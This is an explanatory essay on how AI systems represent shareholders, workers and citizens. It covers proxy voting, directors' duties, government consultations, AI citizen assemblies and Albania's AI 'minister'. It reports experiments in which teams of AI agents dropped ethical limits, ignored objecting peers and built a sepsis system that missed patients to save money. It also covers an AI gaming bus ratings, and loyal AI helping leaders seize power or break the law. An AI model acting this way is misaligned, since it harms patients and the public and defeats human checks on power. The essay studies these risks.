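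The second investor gains $1 million from the chemical company but loses $1.2 million on the firms downstream. Someone with 1% of the chemical company would oppose the plan on financial grounds alone if they also owned more than about 0.83% of the downstream firms. Many savers hold broad index funds, so an AI system that served their financial interests would sometimes refuse a profitable plan. But those interests protect only other companies. If the plan instead harms people who own no shares, both investors gain, and the people harmed must rely on the shareholders' consciences or on the law.

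Serving diversified owners can also hurt customers. Suppose two rival firms could each earn $20 million more by competing less, which would cost their customers $50 million. Someone who owned 1% of both firms would gain $400,000. If each firm's AI served such owners, neither firm would have a reason to undercut the other, even if the AIs never communicated. Hart and Zingales warn that managers who maximise the combined value of several firms could make antitrust law powerless in this way.

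### Selling a clean company

Shareholders who would vote for the clean option may still sell the company to someone who will choose the dirty one. Suppose the chemical company is worth $500 million if it treats its water and $600 million if it doesn't. A bidder offers to buy every share at a price that values the company at $550 million, and announces that if the bid succeeds, anyone who held out will have to sell at a price that values it at $520 million.

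A small shareholder does better by accepting the bid, whatever the others do. If the bid succeeds, accepting avoids the lower price. If it fails, the shareholder has sold at the $550 million valuation and can buy the shares back at $500 million. No small shareholder's choice is likely to decide the outcome, so even people with a high λ hardly feel responsible for it. They all sell, and the bidder makes $50 million. Nobody has a financial reason to buy the dirty company and clean it up, because a buyer who paid $600 million for it would lose $100 million. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

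Giving every shareholder a loyal AI agent would not help. Like the farmers' agents at the reservoir, each would do what was best for its own user, which is to sell. A binding vote would help, because shareholders would then choose the outcome together. American courts have since made such two-price bids difficult, and companies' takeover defences often force a bidder to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales therefore think the drift has weakened but continues wherever directors and fund managers believe the law obliges them to maximise share value.

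### From the saver to the AI

Most savers never vote on a company's policy directly. Suppose Rosa's retirement savings are in an index fund that owns shares in the chemical company, and she would accept a slightly smaller pension to keep the river clean. Her wish could fail to reach the company's AI system at any of four points:

1. Rosa to the fund. The fund votes her shares without asking her. American law tells the managers of private pension plans to act solely in the interest of the plan's members, and people generally interpret this as their financial interest. By Hart and Zingales's figures, institutions own 60% of American public equity and households only 27%.
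2. The fund to the board. Shareholders mostly elect directors and vote on the few proposals that reach the ballot. Companies can exclude many proposals that concern their "ordinary business". In 1951, a court let the Greyhound bus company exclude a proposal to desegregate its buses.
3. The board to the chief executive. The board sets targets and pay, usually in financial terms, and sees mainly the information that managers give it.
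4. The chief executive to the AI. The instruction might be to cut the cost of water treatment by 20%. Nothing in it mentions the river.

Making AI better aligned with whoever instructs it improves only the last step. Even if a company replaced every disobedient employee with obedient AI, as Christiano imagined, Rosa's wish would still have been lost at the first step. AI would represent her better only if people also used it at earlier steps.

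Rosa has little reason to do the work herself. *The AI Will Vote the Shares* (Levine, 2026) points out that someone with a diversified portfolio faces hundreds of votes a year, almost none of which matter to them financially, and that their vote will almost never affect the result. AI could read the documents for her at very little cost, which makes shareholder voting one of the more promising places to try AI representation.

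### AI in proxy voting

Shareholders who don't attend a company's annual meeting can vote by proxy. For decades, fund managers have relied on two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, for research and advice on these votes. Some are now turning to AI instead. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm said it would stop using outside proxy advisers for American companies. Their replacement is Proxy IQ, an AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to an internal memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*. Paul Weiss estimates that the business manages about $4 trillion, while Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, puts the figure at more than $7 trillion. Wells Fargo also left ISS, for an internal platform that runs on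 Broadridge technology, as Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* reports.

*New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proxy IQ gives recommendations to JPMorgan's portfolio managers. It is therefore an AI adviser to the fund. It may make the bank less dependent on ISS and Glass Lewis, but analysing company data doesn't show what savers want.

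The advisers are also under political pressure. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to scrutinise them, and an April 2026 statement by the Department of Labor that advisers to pension plans may owe the members legal duties. An adviser with such duties could face lawsuits if its advice reflected non-financial aims. Several states have passed laws requiring extra disclosure when an adviser recommends voting against management, though courts have blocked some of these laws for now. Most of these measures push funds to favour share value or agree with management, whatever their savers would prefer. Glass Lewis is also turning to AI, and merged with Clarity AI in September 2026 (Dina, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*, 2026).

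Some evidence suggests that AI gives good financial advice on these votes. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) found that votes in line with an AI system's recommendations led to higher share returns and better long-term performance, while the proxy advisers' recommendations did not seem to add value. One reason shareholders voted badly was that they supported management too often. But the study assessed votes by what happened to the company's value, so it doesn't show whether AI would vote well for someone like Rosa, who would give up some of that value.

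In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 an account of his views on corporate governance and asking it about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks from its AI. Claude recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. A second system, which he instructed to follow ISS's principles, agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. Agreement shifted noticeably when he changed the instructions' emphasis, for example from "long-term shareholder value" to "stakeholder accountability", and changes to a proposal's text could reverse a recommendation. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has much of the influence that the proxy advisers had, and people who write proposals have a reason to tailor them to the AI.

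General-purpose models are also inconsistent. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, tested models on contested votes by asking each model the same questions at different times and places. In 38% of the contests, a model changed its vote at least once. A fund could reduce the inconsistency by asking many times and taking the most common answer, but a saver who asked once would not know the answer was unstable.

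In a January 2026 speech, Brian Daly of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recommended AI agents as a cheap way to check hundreds of company documents against an investment manager's stated values. He added that someone needs to review what the agents produce, and that managers need not vote on everything. He also praised funds that let investors direct their own share of the votes. The full text of the speech is in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*.

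### Passing votes back to investors

Vanguard runs one of the largest of these programmes. Investors choose one of several voting policies, and the fund votes their portion of its shares accordingly. By July 2025, more than 82,000 people had chosen a policy, according to Vanguard (2025). They held nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion eligible, or about 3.4%. No policy attracted more than 35% of them, which suggests that a single policy for the whole fund would misrepresent most participants. The programme has since grown to about 22 million eligible investors (Vanguard, 2026), and Cooley's *Lots of New Technology Options for Retail Investors* reports a plan to include all of Vanguard's American equity index funds by the end of 2027.

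A menu of policies is still a crude way to represent someone. An investor may want strict climate rules in general but make an exception for the industry she works in. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes giving each investor an AI that learns such views from questionnaires and interviews, then estimates the probability that the investor would support each proposal. The fund adds up the probabilities, weighting each by the investor's share of the money:

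support = Σ vᵢpᵢ

where vᵢ is an investor's share of the fund and pᵢ is the estimated probability. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* also allows the fund to round each probability to a definite yes or no before adding them up. The choice can change the result. Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and their probabilities of support are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. Without rounding, support is 0.18 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 53%. With rounding, the largest investor becomes a definite no and support falls to 40%. A fund that voted all its shares with the majority would vote yes in the first case and no in the second.

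This remains a proposal. The closest product on the market appears to be iconik's, which lets investors set up a profile of their values and then votes for them automatically. Financial Planning's *Envestnet partnership brings personalized proxy voting to advisors and clients* does not describe it as AI. Governance Intelligence reports that ExxonMobil and the AI company BigBear.ai are piloting a much simpler form of automation, in which small shareholders can choose to have their shares always voted as the board recommends. This may raise turnout, but if Bakker and colleagues are right that shareholders already support management too often, it could make the votes worse.

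Even a perfect AI representative could vote only on proposals that reach the ballot, so Rosa's AI might never get to use what it has learned about her views on the river. In November 2025, the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most company decisions to exclude shareholder proposals. The number of proposals hit a new low in 2026, although support for those that went to a vote rose to 27.9% (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

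### Teams of AI agents inside a company

Even if the board decides how much profit to give up for the sake of the river and tells its AI, the result may depend on whether the company uses one agent or a team. In the experiment that Großmann cited against the idea that alignment carries over to groups, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026).

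Ten of the tasks were requests for business advice, which the researchers based on cases where American regulators had punished companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender whose most popular articles were often false, and a system to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI judge scored the business advice on its commercial value and on how well it followed the ethical principles in Claude's constitution. For the software, the researchers measured results directly, including the share of sepsis cases missed.

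The table shows the teams' average score minus the single agents' score, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business advice | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With the older model, teams got better business results but behaved less ethically than single agents on all three kinds of task. Single agents refused requests more often, but this explained only about 22% of the ethical gap on business advice. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on two kinds of task and stayed the same on the third. OpenAI's GPT models showed little or no gap, though one scored poorly on ethics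 whether it worked alone or in a team.

The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. A manager agent split the work into narrow pieces, and any ethical limit it didn't write into a piece tended to disappear. When agents giving business advice raised objections, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had itself designed a more balanced method.

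Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and a remedy, using five Claude models. Their main sepsis test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had the condition. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a system that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No system could meet both targets. Catching 95% of cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445, but the budget allows for treating at most 14, which would miss at least half of the cases.

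Teams of one manager and eight programmers leaned much further towards saving money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have used the model's general ability, or tests of a single agent, to predict how its team would behave.

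Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had done these three things. This statistical association doesn't prove that skipping these steps caused the harm, and it was weaker on the news task.

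Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of single agents. It also worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap.

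The single agents may not have chosen correctly. The instructions contained two incompatible goals, so both single agents and teams had to fail at one, and a hospital with little money might have wanted the cheaper system. But the hospital would probably want to make that choice itself. In these experiments, using a team instead of a single agent changed how many patients the system missed, even though nobody had asked for a different balance between lives and costs.

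### What directors owe when they delegate

Company law is also meant to make particular people responsible for the whole company. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors have a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to enrich themselves at the company's expense, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. They may let others run the business, but only under the board's direction. Every director must also be human, so an AI system can advise the board but can't join it.

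Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute describes these experts as persons, and it is unclear whether a report directly from an AI system would give directors the same protection. A cautious board would ask a human officer to check the report and take responsibility for it.

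Directors also have a duty of oversight. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, they have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and to respond to its warnings. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a deadly outbreak of listeria. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that let AI agents run a factory and never asked for reports on their failures could face a similar claim. The duty would matter most if boards stopped checking an AI chief executive because its results were good.

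These duties control how directors decide much more than what they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely overturn an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. Hart and Zingales say the rule shields boards from most lawsuits unless they enrich themselves or openly admit that they aren't maximising value. They cite Martin Shkreli, whose company Turing raised the price of a drug fifty-fold. He said his duty to shareholders required the increase, but they think he could easily have chosen not to make it. A board could therefore tell its AI to keep treating the waste water, and probably defend the decision as good for the company's reputation.

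The law is less settled on what an AI agent may do within a broad instruction. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when the agent should ask for consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, or who pays if it causes harm. A board that tells an AI system to raise profits by 10% leaves the same questions open, with more money and more people at risk.

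### Workers and other people affected

Some economists think companies should also serve the people who work for them, supply them or lend to them. One argument is that contracts can't cover everything. Suppose a worker spends five years learning to run a machine that only one factory uses, because her managers have always treated such jobs as secure. Her skill is worth little anywhere else, so once she has it, the company could cut her pay and she would have little choice but to accept. If workers expect this, they won't learn such skills, and the company will be worse off too.

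Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that hostile bidders could profit by buying companies and breaking unwritten promises of this kind. An AI manager might break such promises without a takeover. A human manager may remember what the company promised and feel bound by it, while an AI system given a profit target and the written contracts might see only that a worker is paid more than she could earn elsewhere.

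The main argument against serving everyone is that it makes directors harder to hold to account. Shareholders disagree about many things, but nearly all of them want profits. A chief executive with several goals can excuse poor profits by saying they helped workers, and job cuts by saying they helped shareholders. Hart and Zingales see the same danger in asking directors to serve shareholders' ethical concerns. They also doubt that benefit corporations, companies whose legal purposes include a positive effect on society, will manage to write missions that are clear, flexible and enforceable.

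AI could make the trade-offs easier to inspect. Suppose closing a factory would save the shareholders $10 million and cost the workers $15 million. An AI system that gives workers' losses a weight *w* would recommend closure if *w* is below two-thirds. An auditor could read the weight and check whether the system applied it, which is hard to do with a manager's judgment. But the workers would have no say in the weight and no way to change it, so in Pitkin's terms, the AI might act in their interest without being authorised by them or accountable to them.

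Existing laws differ in the same way. British directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders, and in doing so must consider employees, suppliers, the community and the environment. Workers cannot easily enforce this duty themselves. In Germany, employees of companies with more than 2,000 workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties, but the workers would still have some influence over who instructs the company's AI. However, the members of such a board have more varied aims, which are harder to combine into one instruction.

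Giving workers seats on the board would not necessarily protect anyone outside the company. If releasing waste water into a river saved jobs as well as money, workers and shareholders might both vote for it, and people downstream would need a government to stop the company.

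## Governments and their constituents

If the chemical company's owners and workers agree to release untreated water into the river, the people downstream depend on their government to forbid it. That government may use AI too. The table shows four jobs the government could give an AI system when considering a limit on wastewater.

| Job | Example | Principal | How someone downstream could object |
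| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning what constituents want | Summarising 40,000 public comments on the limit | The ministry that runs the consultation | Check how the AI classified her comment, and complain to the ministry |
| Advising officials | Forecasting the cost of each possible limit | The elected government | Ask to see the advice, or have a member of parliament question the minister |
| Carrying out decisions | Reading pollution sensors and issuing fines | The agency, within the law | Appeal to the agency or a court |
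| Deciding | Setting the limit | The voters, if they authorised this; otherwise whoever writes the AI's instructions | Vote for a government that will change the system or switch it off |

An AI that advises a government can end up making its decisions without anyone announcing the change. A minister who routinely approves an AI's recommendations without reading them has let the AI decide. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and critics replied that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson still made the decisions and answered for them, but Swedes could not tell which ones the chatbots had influenced.

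The right to appeal protects people less if they have to prove an automated system wrong. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, checked welfare payments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would seem to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed. The government sent unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had to find old payslips to clear themselves. The scheme used simple arithmetic, and a good AI system would not have made the same error. But better software would not have stopped the government from continuing the scheme for years despite warnings that it was illegal.

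### How far governments follow public opinion now

If governments already ignored most people, AI would not make representation worse. The best-known evidence that they do is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US national policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened. They estimated how much the outcome depended on the views of people with middle incomes, people near the top of the income scale, and organised interest groups. The estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups, and an amount indistinguishable from zero (0.03) for people with middle incomes.

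Other political scientists dispute what this means. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the same questions. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Such frequent agreement also makes it hard for a statistical model to separate the two groups' influence. Gilens and Page's model left most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

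Gilens called what the critics describe "democracy by coincidence". If governments do what the affluent want, and ordinary people usually want the same thing, ordinary people usually get what they want without having any power. This matters for AI because the two groups could stop wanting the same things. For example, people who own AI companies may want quite different taxes from people who lose their jobs to AI.

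Governments often depart from majority opinion even when there is no contest between classes. Lax and Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), compared opinion and policy on 39 issues across the American states and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Some of those mismatches may be good, such as when a legislature protects an unpopular minority against the majority's wishes. But policy matches opinion rarely enough that AI could plausibly improve the match, at least where officials don't know what people want.

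### Consultations that AI reads

Britain now regularly uses AI for the most modest of the four jobs. In 2025, the UK government tested an AI tool called Consult on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool identified common themes in more than 2,000 responses and sorted each response by theme. The UK government reported that the results were nearly identical to those of officials. Later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for about £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking its work.

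In an earlier test in 2024, Australia's financial regulator had people score summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry without telling them that AI had written some. The human summaries scored 81% and the AI summaries 47%. The model was Llama 2, which is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But the test was good, and governments could repeat it.

Agreement with human readers is also a limited measure of success. Suppose 39,990 of the 40,000 comments on the waste-water limit are about jobs and fish, and the other ten point out that the company's pipe is just upstream of a town's drinking-water intake. A summary of the most common themes could match the officials' own summary almost perfectly and still leave out the most important fact. American agencies must respond to significant comments however few people make them, so an evaluation should check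 whether the AI finds those comments.

Another weakness of consultations is that officials may not know who is commenting. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to American regulators in 2017 about internet rules were fake. Language models make it easy to write millions of fake comments that are all different.

AI can also help residents respond to one another. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, invited people to suggest improvements to the area and vote on each other's ideas online. Nearly 8,000 took part, and Google's AI helped summarise about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes. More than half of the ideas had at least 80% support. This agreement is encouraging, but the participants were volunteers who did not have to say which ideas they would give up to pay for others, and the local government was not bound by the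 results.

Politicians can also use the same information to change people's opinions instead of following them. A ministry that knows which residents worry about fish and which about jobs could send each group a different argument for a policy it has already chosen. Residents who respond to a consultation have little control over this unless the law limits how the ministry may use their views.

### One system that combines everyone's wishes

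Kosoy's "direct democracy" AI would go much further, because the population's combined wishes would direct the system itself. If there were only a few powerful single-user systems, someone could hijack the interface, which Kosoy called a single point of failure. A system designed from the start to take input from everyone would avoid this because it would have no privileged user.

For a single-user AI to fairly represent millions of people, somebody also has to work out by hand how to combine their preferences into its input. Kosoy warned that a powerful AI could amplify any fault in the solution. For example, suppose a city collects ratings of its buses only from people who ride them. A council that adds a few buses to raise the ratings will do little harm, but an AI that pursues the ratings as hard as it can might remove the wheelchair ramps, because boarding would be faster and the people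 who need the ramps could no longer ride the buses or rate them.

A democratic design would remove these dangers only if its builders also had a good rule for combining preferences, protection against people who misreport theirs, and an interface that is easy to use and hard to hack. Someone who could forge a million residents' inputs would have much the same power as someone who hijacked a single-user AI. Kosoy listed all three requirements as research problems, and added that politicians would have to adopt the solutions.

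The builders would also have to decide whose input counts. Konya and colleagues suggest that a system should follow the will of the people it affects. That would be all of humanity for a system that affects everyone, like one run by the United Nations, and a smaller group for a local government's system. If the river crosses a border, those affected would include people who can't vote in the country that regulates the chemical company, and few governments would accept giving them a say.

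Language models make part of the idea practical. *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, a forum post, proposes having citizens describe their concerns in their own words and using a model to merge them into a document of "Collective Views". By its estimate, combining a hundred people's views used to take about five hours of human work, and many copies of a model could now combine the views of millions within an hour. The post presents the document as a way to hold the government to account, since anyone could compare it with what the government does. This is less radical than Kosoy's idea because the government would still make the decisions.

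Christiano said little about why he thought such a procedure probably shouldn't replace the state. One reason to agree with him is that a state does more than combine preferences. A parliament also investigates ministers, hears witnesses and gives the losing side a public role as the opposition. If an AI system got the public's preferences wrong, there would be no opposition ready to replace it.

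Kosoy's case is strongest if Christiano is wrong about how well existing institutions would hold up. Kosoy thought states might have to spread access to AI by regulation to stop a free market from concentrating power. Kosoy compared this to physical force, which states monopolise because they could not otherwise uphold the law. But a state that had already stopped responding to its citizens would have no reason to impose such regulation. Kosoy's proposal for a democratic AI therefore also depends on a state that already works fairly well.

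### An assembly of citizens' representatives

A state could give each citizen an AI representative instead of building one system for everyone. *One Person, One Bot* proposes that each citizen's agent vote on every bill, with its owner free to step in. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a massive legislature in which millions of such agents would debate. Helm-Burger (2024), in *Constituency-sized AI congress?*, would have the agents debate at superhuman speed to find compromises that benefit everyone, and people would then vote on the final proposals.

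If people had to buy their own agents, the rich would have better ones. Kulveit similarly objects in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states will have AI representatives too, probably more powerful ones. Today a person suing a large company faces other humans and can sometimes outsmart them, but a cheap personal AI would probably lose to a company's most expensive one. Kulveit concludes that people would need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

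A commenter on the essay suggested a stricter version of the proposal. The government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI to customise with their own values, and these agents would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament the size of the population. The government would have to ban unregulated competition between agents outside this parliament. This answers the objection about unequal agents, but only by giving the government a great deal of control over the citizens' representatives.

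Whoever trains the agents can influence all of them at once. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe how this could happen on their platform Habermolt during a discussion of banning social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if an agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A government that wanted the ban could therefore sway the result by choosing the interview questions, without falsifying any votes.

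Citizens could choose between agents from independent suppliers, and outsiders could audit them. But the more the suppliers compete, the harder it is to keep the agents equally capable. As a compromise, all the agents might use the same model, with interview questions and instructions that the public can inspect, while citizens choose which organisation interviews them. Citizens would still have to notice when their agent was wrong, and agents are less reliable on unfamiliar questions, which people are also least able to check.

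Auditing an agent that negotiates is harder still. A commenter on Helm-Burger's proposal pointed out that many Americans want cheap housing but don't want anyone to build near them. An agent that gave up the second wish to get the first might be serving its owner well, but it would look like betrayal to the owner. Helm-Burger replied that people could tell their agents to be blunter and less strategic. That would make the agents easier to check, but they would lose some of the deals that made them useful.

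An assembly of ten million agents would also need a way to set its agenda. If each agent submitted one proposal, the assembly would have ten million to vote on. Switzerland requires 100,000 signatures to force a vote on a change to the constitution, and the effort of collecting them filters out most ideas. AI agents could sign in a moment, so a similar threshold would filter out far fewer. A committee could select the proposals, but it would have some of the power that a parliamentary leadership has now. Choosing them by lot would prevent this, but an urgent proposal might wait for years. Helm-Burger suggests a final vote by the people, which would let them reject bad proposals, but good ones might still never reach the ballot.

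Minorities face a different danger, which is being outvoted on issues that matter more to them than to the majority. Suppose 20% of a town speak a minority language and want a bilingual school, which everyone else opposes because it would cost them a little. If the town votes on the school alone, it loses by 80% to 20%. Another 45% want a stadium, and the remaining 35% are against it. The minority mildly opposes the stadium too, so the stadium also loses, by 55% to 45%. The minority's AI agents could offer to support the stadium if its supporters vote for the school, and both would then pass with 65%. AI agents could find trades like this much faster than politicians.

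AI agents representing citizens in an assembly could find harmful agreements as fast as beneficial ones. If a town had a school that only 20% of residents wanted, the agents of the other 80% could agree to close it and share the savings. Equal votes and equally capable agents would not prevent this. The minority would need rights that the assembly could not vote away, and courts to enforce them. Ordinary democracies have the same problem, but they change their laws slowly, which gives minorities time to organise or sue. An assembly of AI agents could work continuously, so it would need deliberate delays to give minorities that time.

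Low and Duys accept that people could also game their system by sending in several agents or giving an agent exaggerated views. A state could prevent duplicates by tying each agent to a citizen's identity, but it would then know how every citizen's agent voted unless the ballot was secret.

Agents that argue on people's behalf also take away their chance to learn, and sometimes change their minds, by arguing with one another. Low and Duys therefore present such agents as a way to include people who would otherwise be absent, and do not want them to replace those who already take part.

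### Parties and candidates that use AI

No country has an assembly like this, but a few politicians have used AI to take instructions from the public. The most successful is Takahiro Anno, a Japanese engineer. He came fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, after an AI version of him answered about 8,600 questions from voters. He then founded a party, Team Mirai, which let people discuss its manifesto with a chatbot. The chatbot turned their comments into proposed changes for the party's staff to consider. Team Mirai won one seat in the upper house in July 2025 and 11 in the lower house in February 2026.

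Those results show that voters will support a party that works this way, though some may have been drawn to its youth or its policies instead. The elected members are human, and voters can remove them. The party's staff choose which suggestions to accept, so the chatbot lets them hear from a wider range of people but doesn't bind them to anyone's wishes.

Attempts to put AI in charge have attracted much less support. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott promised to vote in parliament however users of an AI character called "AI Steve" told him to, and he got 179 votes. Another Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, said in September 2025 that an AI would become its leader after its founder left. The party, which had no seats in the national parliament, said the AI would mainly allocate resources and would not tell members what to do.

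### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had helped people use the state's online services since January, and put it in charge of public procurement. Procurement was a notorious source of corruption, and Rama promised that tenders would become 100% free of it. He argued that Diella had no cousins to favour. He also joked that it was "very loyal to her father", the journalist Nicole Anliker reported.

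The title suggested that an AI would decide who won government contracts. But according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), Rama also said that the government was not delegating final decisions and that Diella would process data and give quick answers. In the table's terms, this would make Diella an adviser to the elected government. An IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

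After a year, it was unclear whether Diella was doing even that much. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigated the system but could not establish what role it had in tenders. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications. There is therefore no result yet on whether AI reduced corruption.

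Meanwhile, prosecutors accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). A court placed the agency's director under house arrest. ABC Color notes that nothing so far indicates that anyone used Diella itself to commit a crime. If the accusations are true, though, the people who controlled Diella were the kind it was supposed to guard against. An honest system would be little protection against officials who could change its instructions or award contracts without it.

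The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella, Albania's AI minister, made a mistake. Thirty-nine opposition MPs challenged the decrees behind its appointment, and the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in October 2026. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) summarises the court's reasons, which largely undercut Diella's status as a minister. The court found that Diella is a tool with no legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. It also found that using AI cannot create or transfer public powers, and that the official who holds a power by law stays responsible for whatever the AI does. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also wanted a clear legal basis for such systems, human oversight, and a way to suspend them if someone tampers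 with the data.

The court made these remarks without ruling on the substance of the complaint, because it found that the decrees were not the kind of general rule it could review and that the members of parliament lacked standing to bring the dispute about powers. Two judges dissented, wanting a full hearing and arguing that a minister must be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility. The majority's rule gives a losing bidder an official to blame. The rule would be more useful if the government had also named that official in advance.

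Rama has since moved towards openness. In November 2026, he announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement, and said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). Under the new model, AI is to analyse risks and prepare documents (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). These tasks are more limited than the original promise implied, and bidders could contest the results. If the manual checks work as described, they will probably protect bidders better than an incorruptible minister would.

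### Officials who can refuse an order

Rama's joke about loyalty points to a danger that grows as AI gets better. Governments depend on large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. The legislators voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it gave part of the credit for the quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly.

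Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need many people's cooperation to seize power. Such AI would be directly aligned with the head of government, and making it more reliable would increase the danger. If the state also no longer needed its people's taxes, it would have even less reason to restrain itself.

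Replacing officials with copies of one AI system can weaken a check on unlawful orders, because the copies will probably all make the same choice. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of an AI system with the same 10% chance of refusing do the work instead, the order has about a 90% chance of success. The real figure for officials would be higher than 12%, because they influence one another and a leader planning a coup will promote loyal ones. But if developers can make the system refuse such orders reliably, every copy will refuse.

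In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose that developers build AI agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. They call an agent that would break it an "AI henchman". The law would impose duties directly on the agents, without giving them the rights of a person. Governments would have to ensure that their AI agents refuse to break the law before using them in sensitive work. For example, if a minister told an AI inspectorate to ignore a chemical plant because its owner was a donor, the system would follow the pollution law instead of the minister's instruction.

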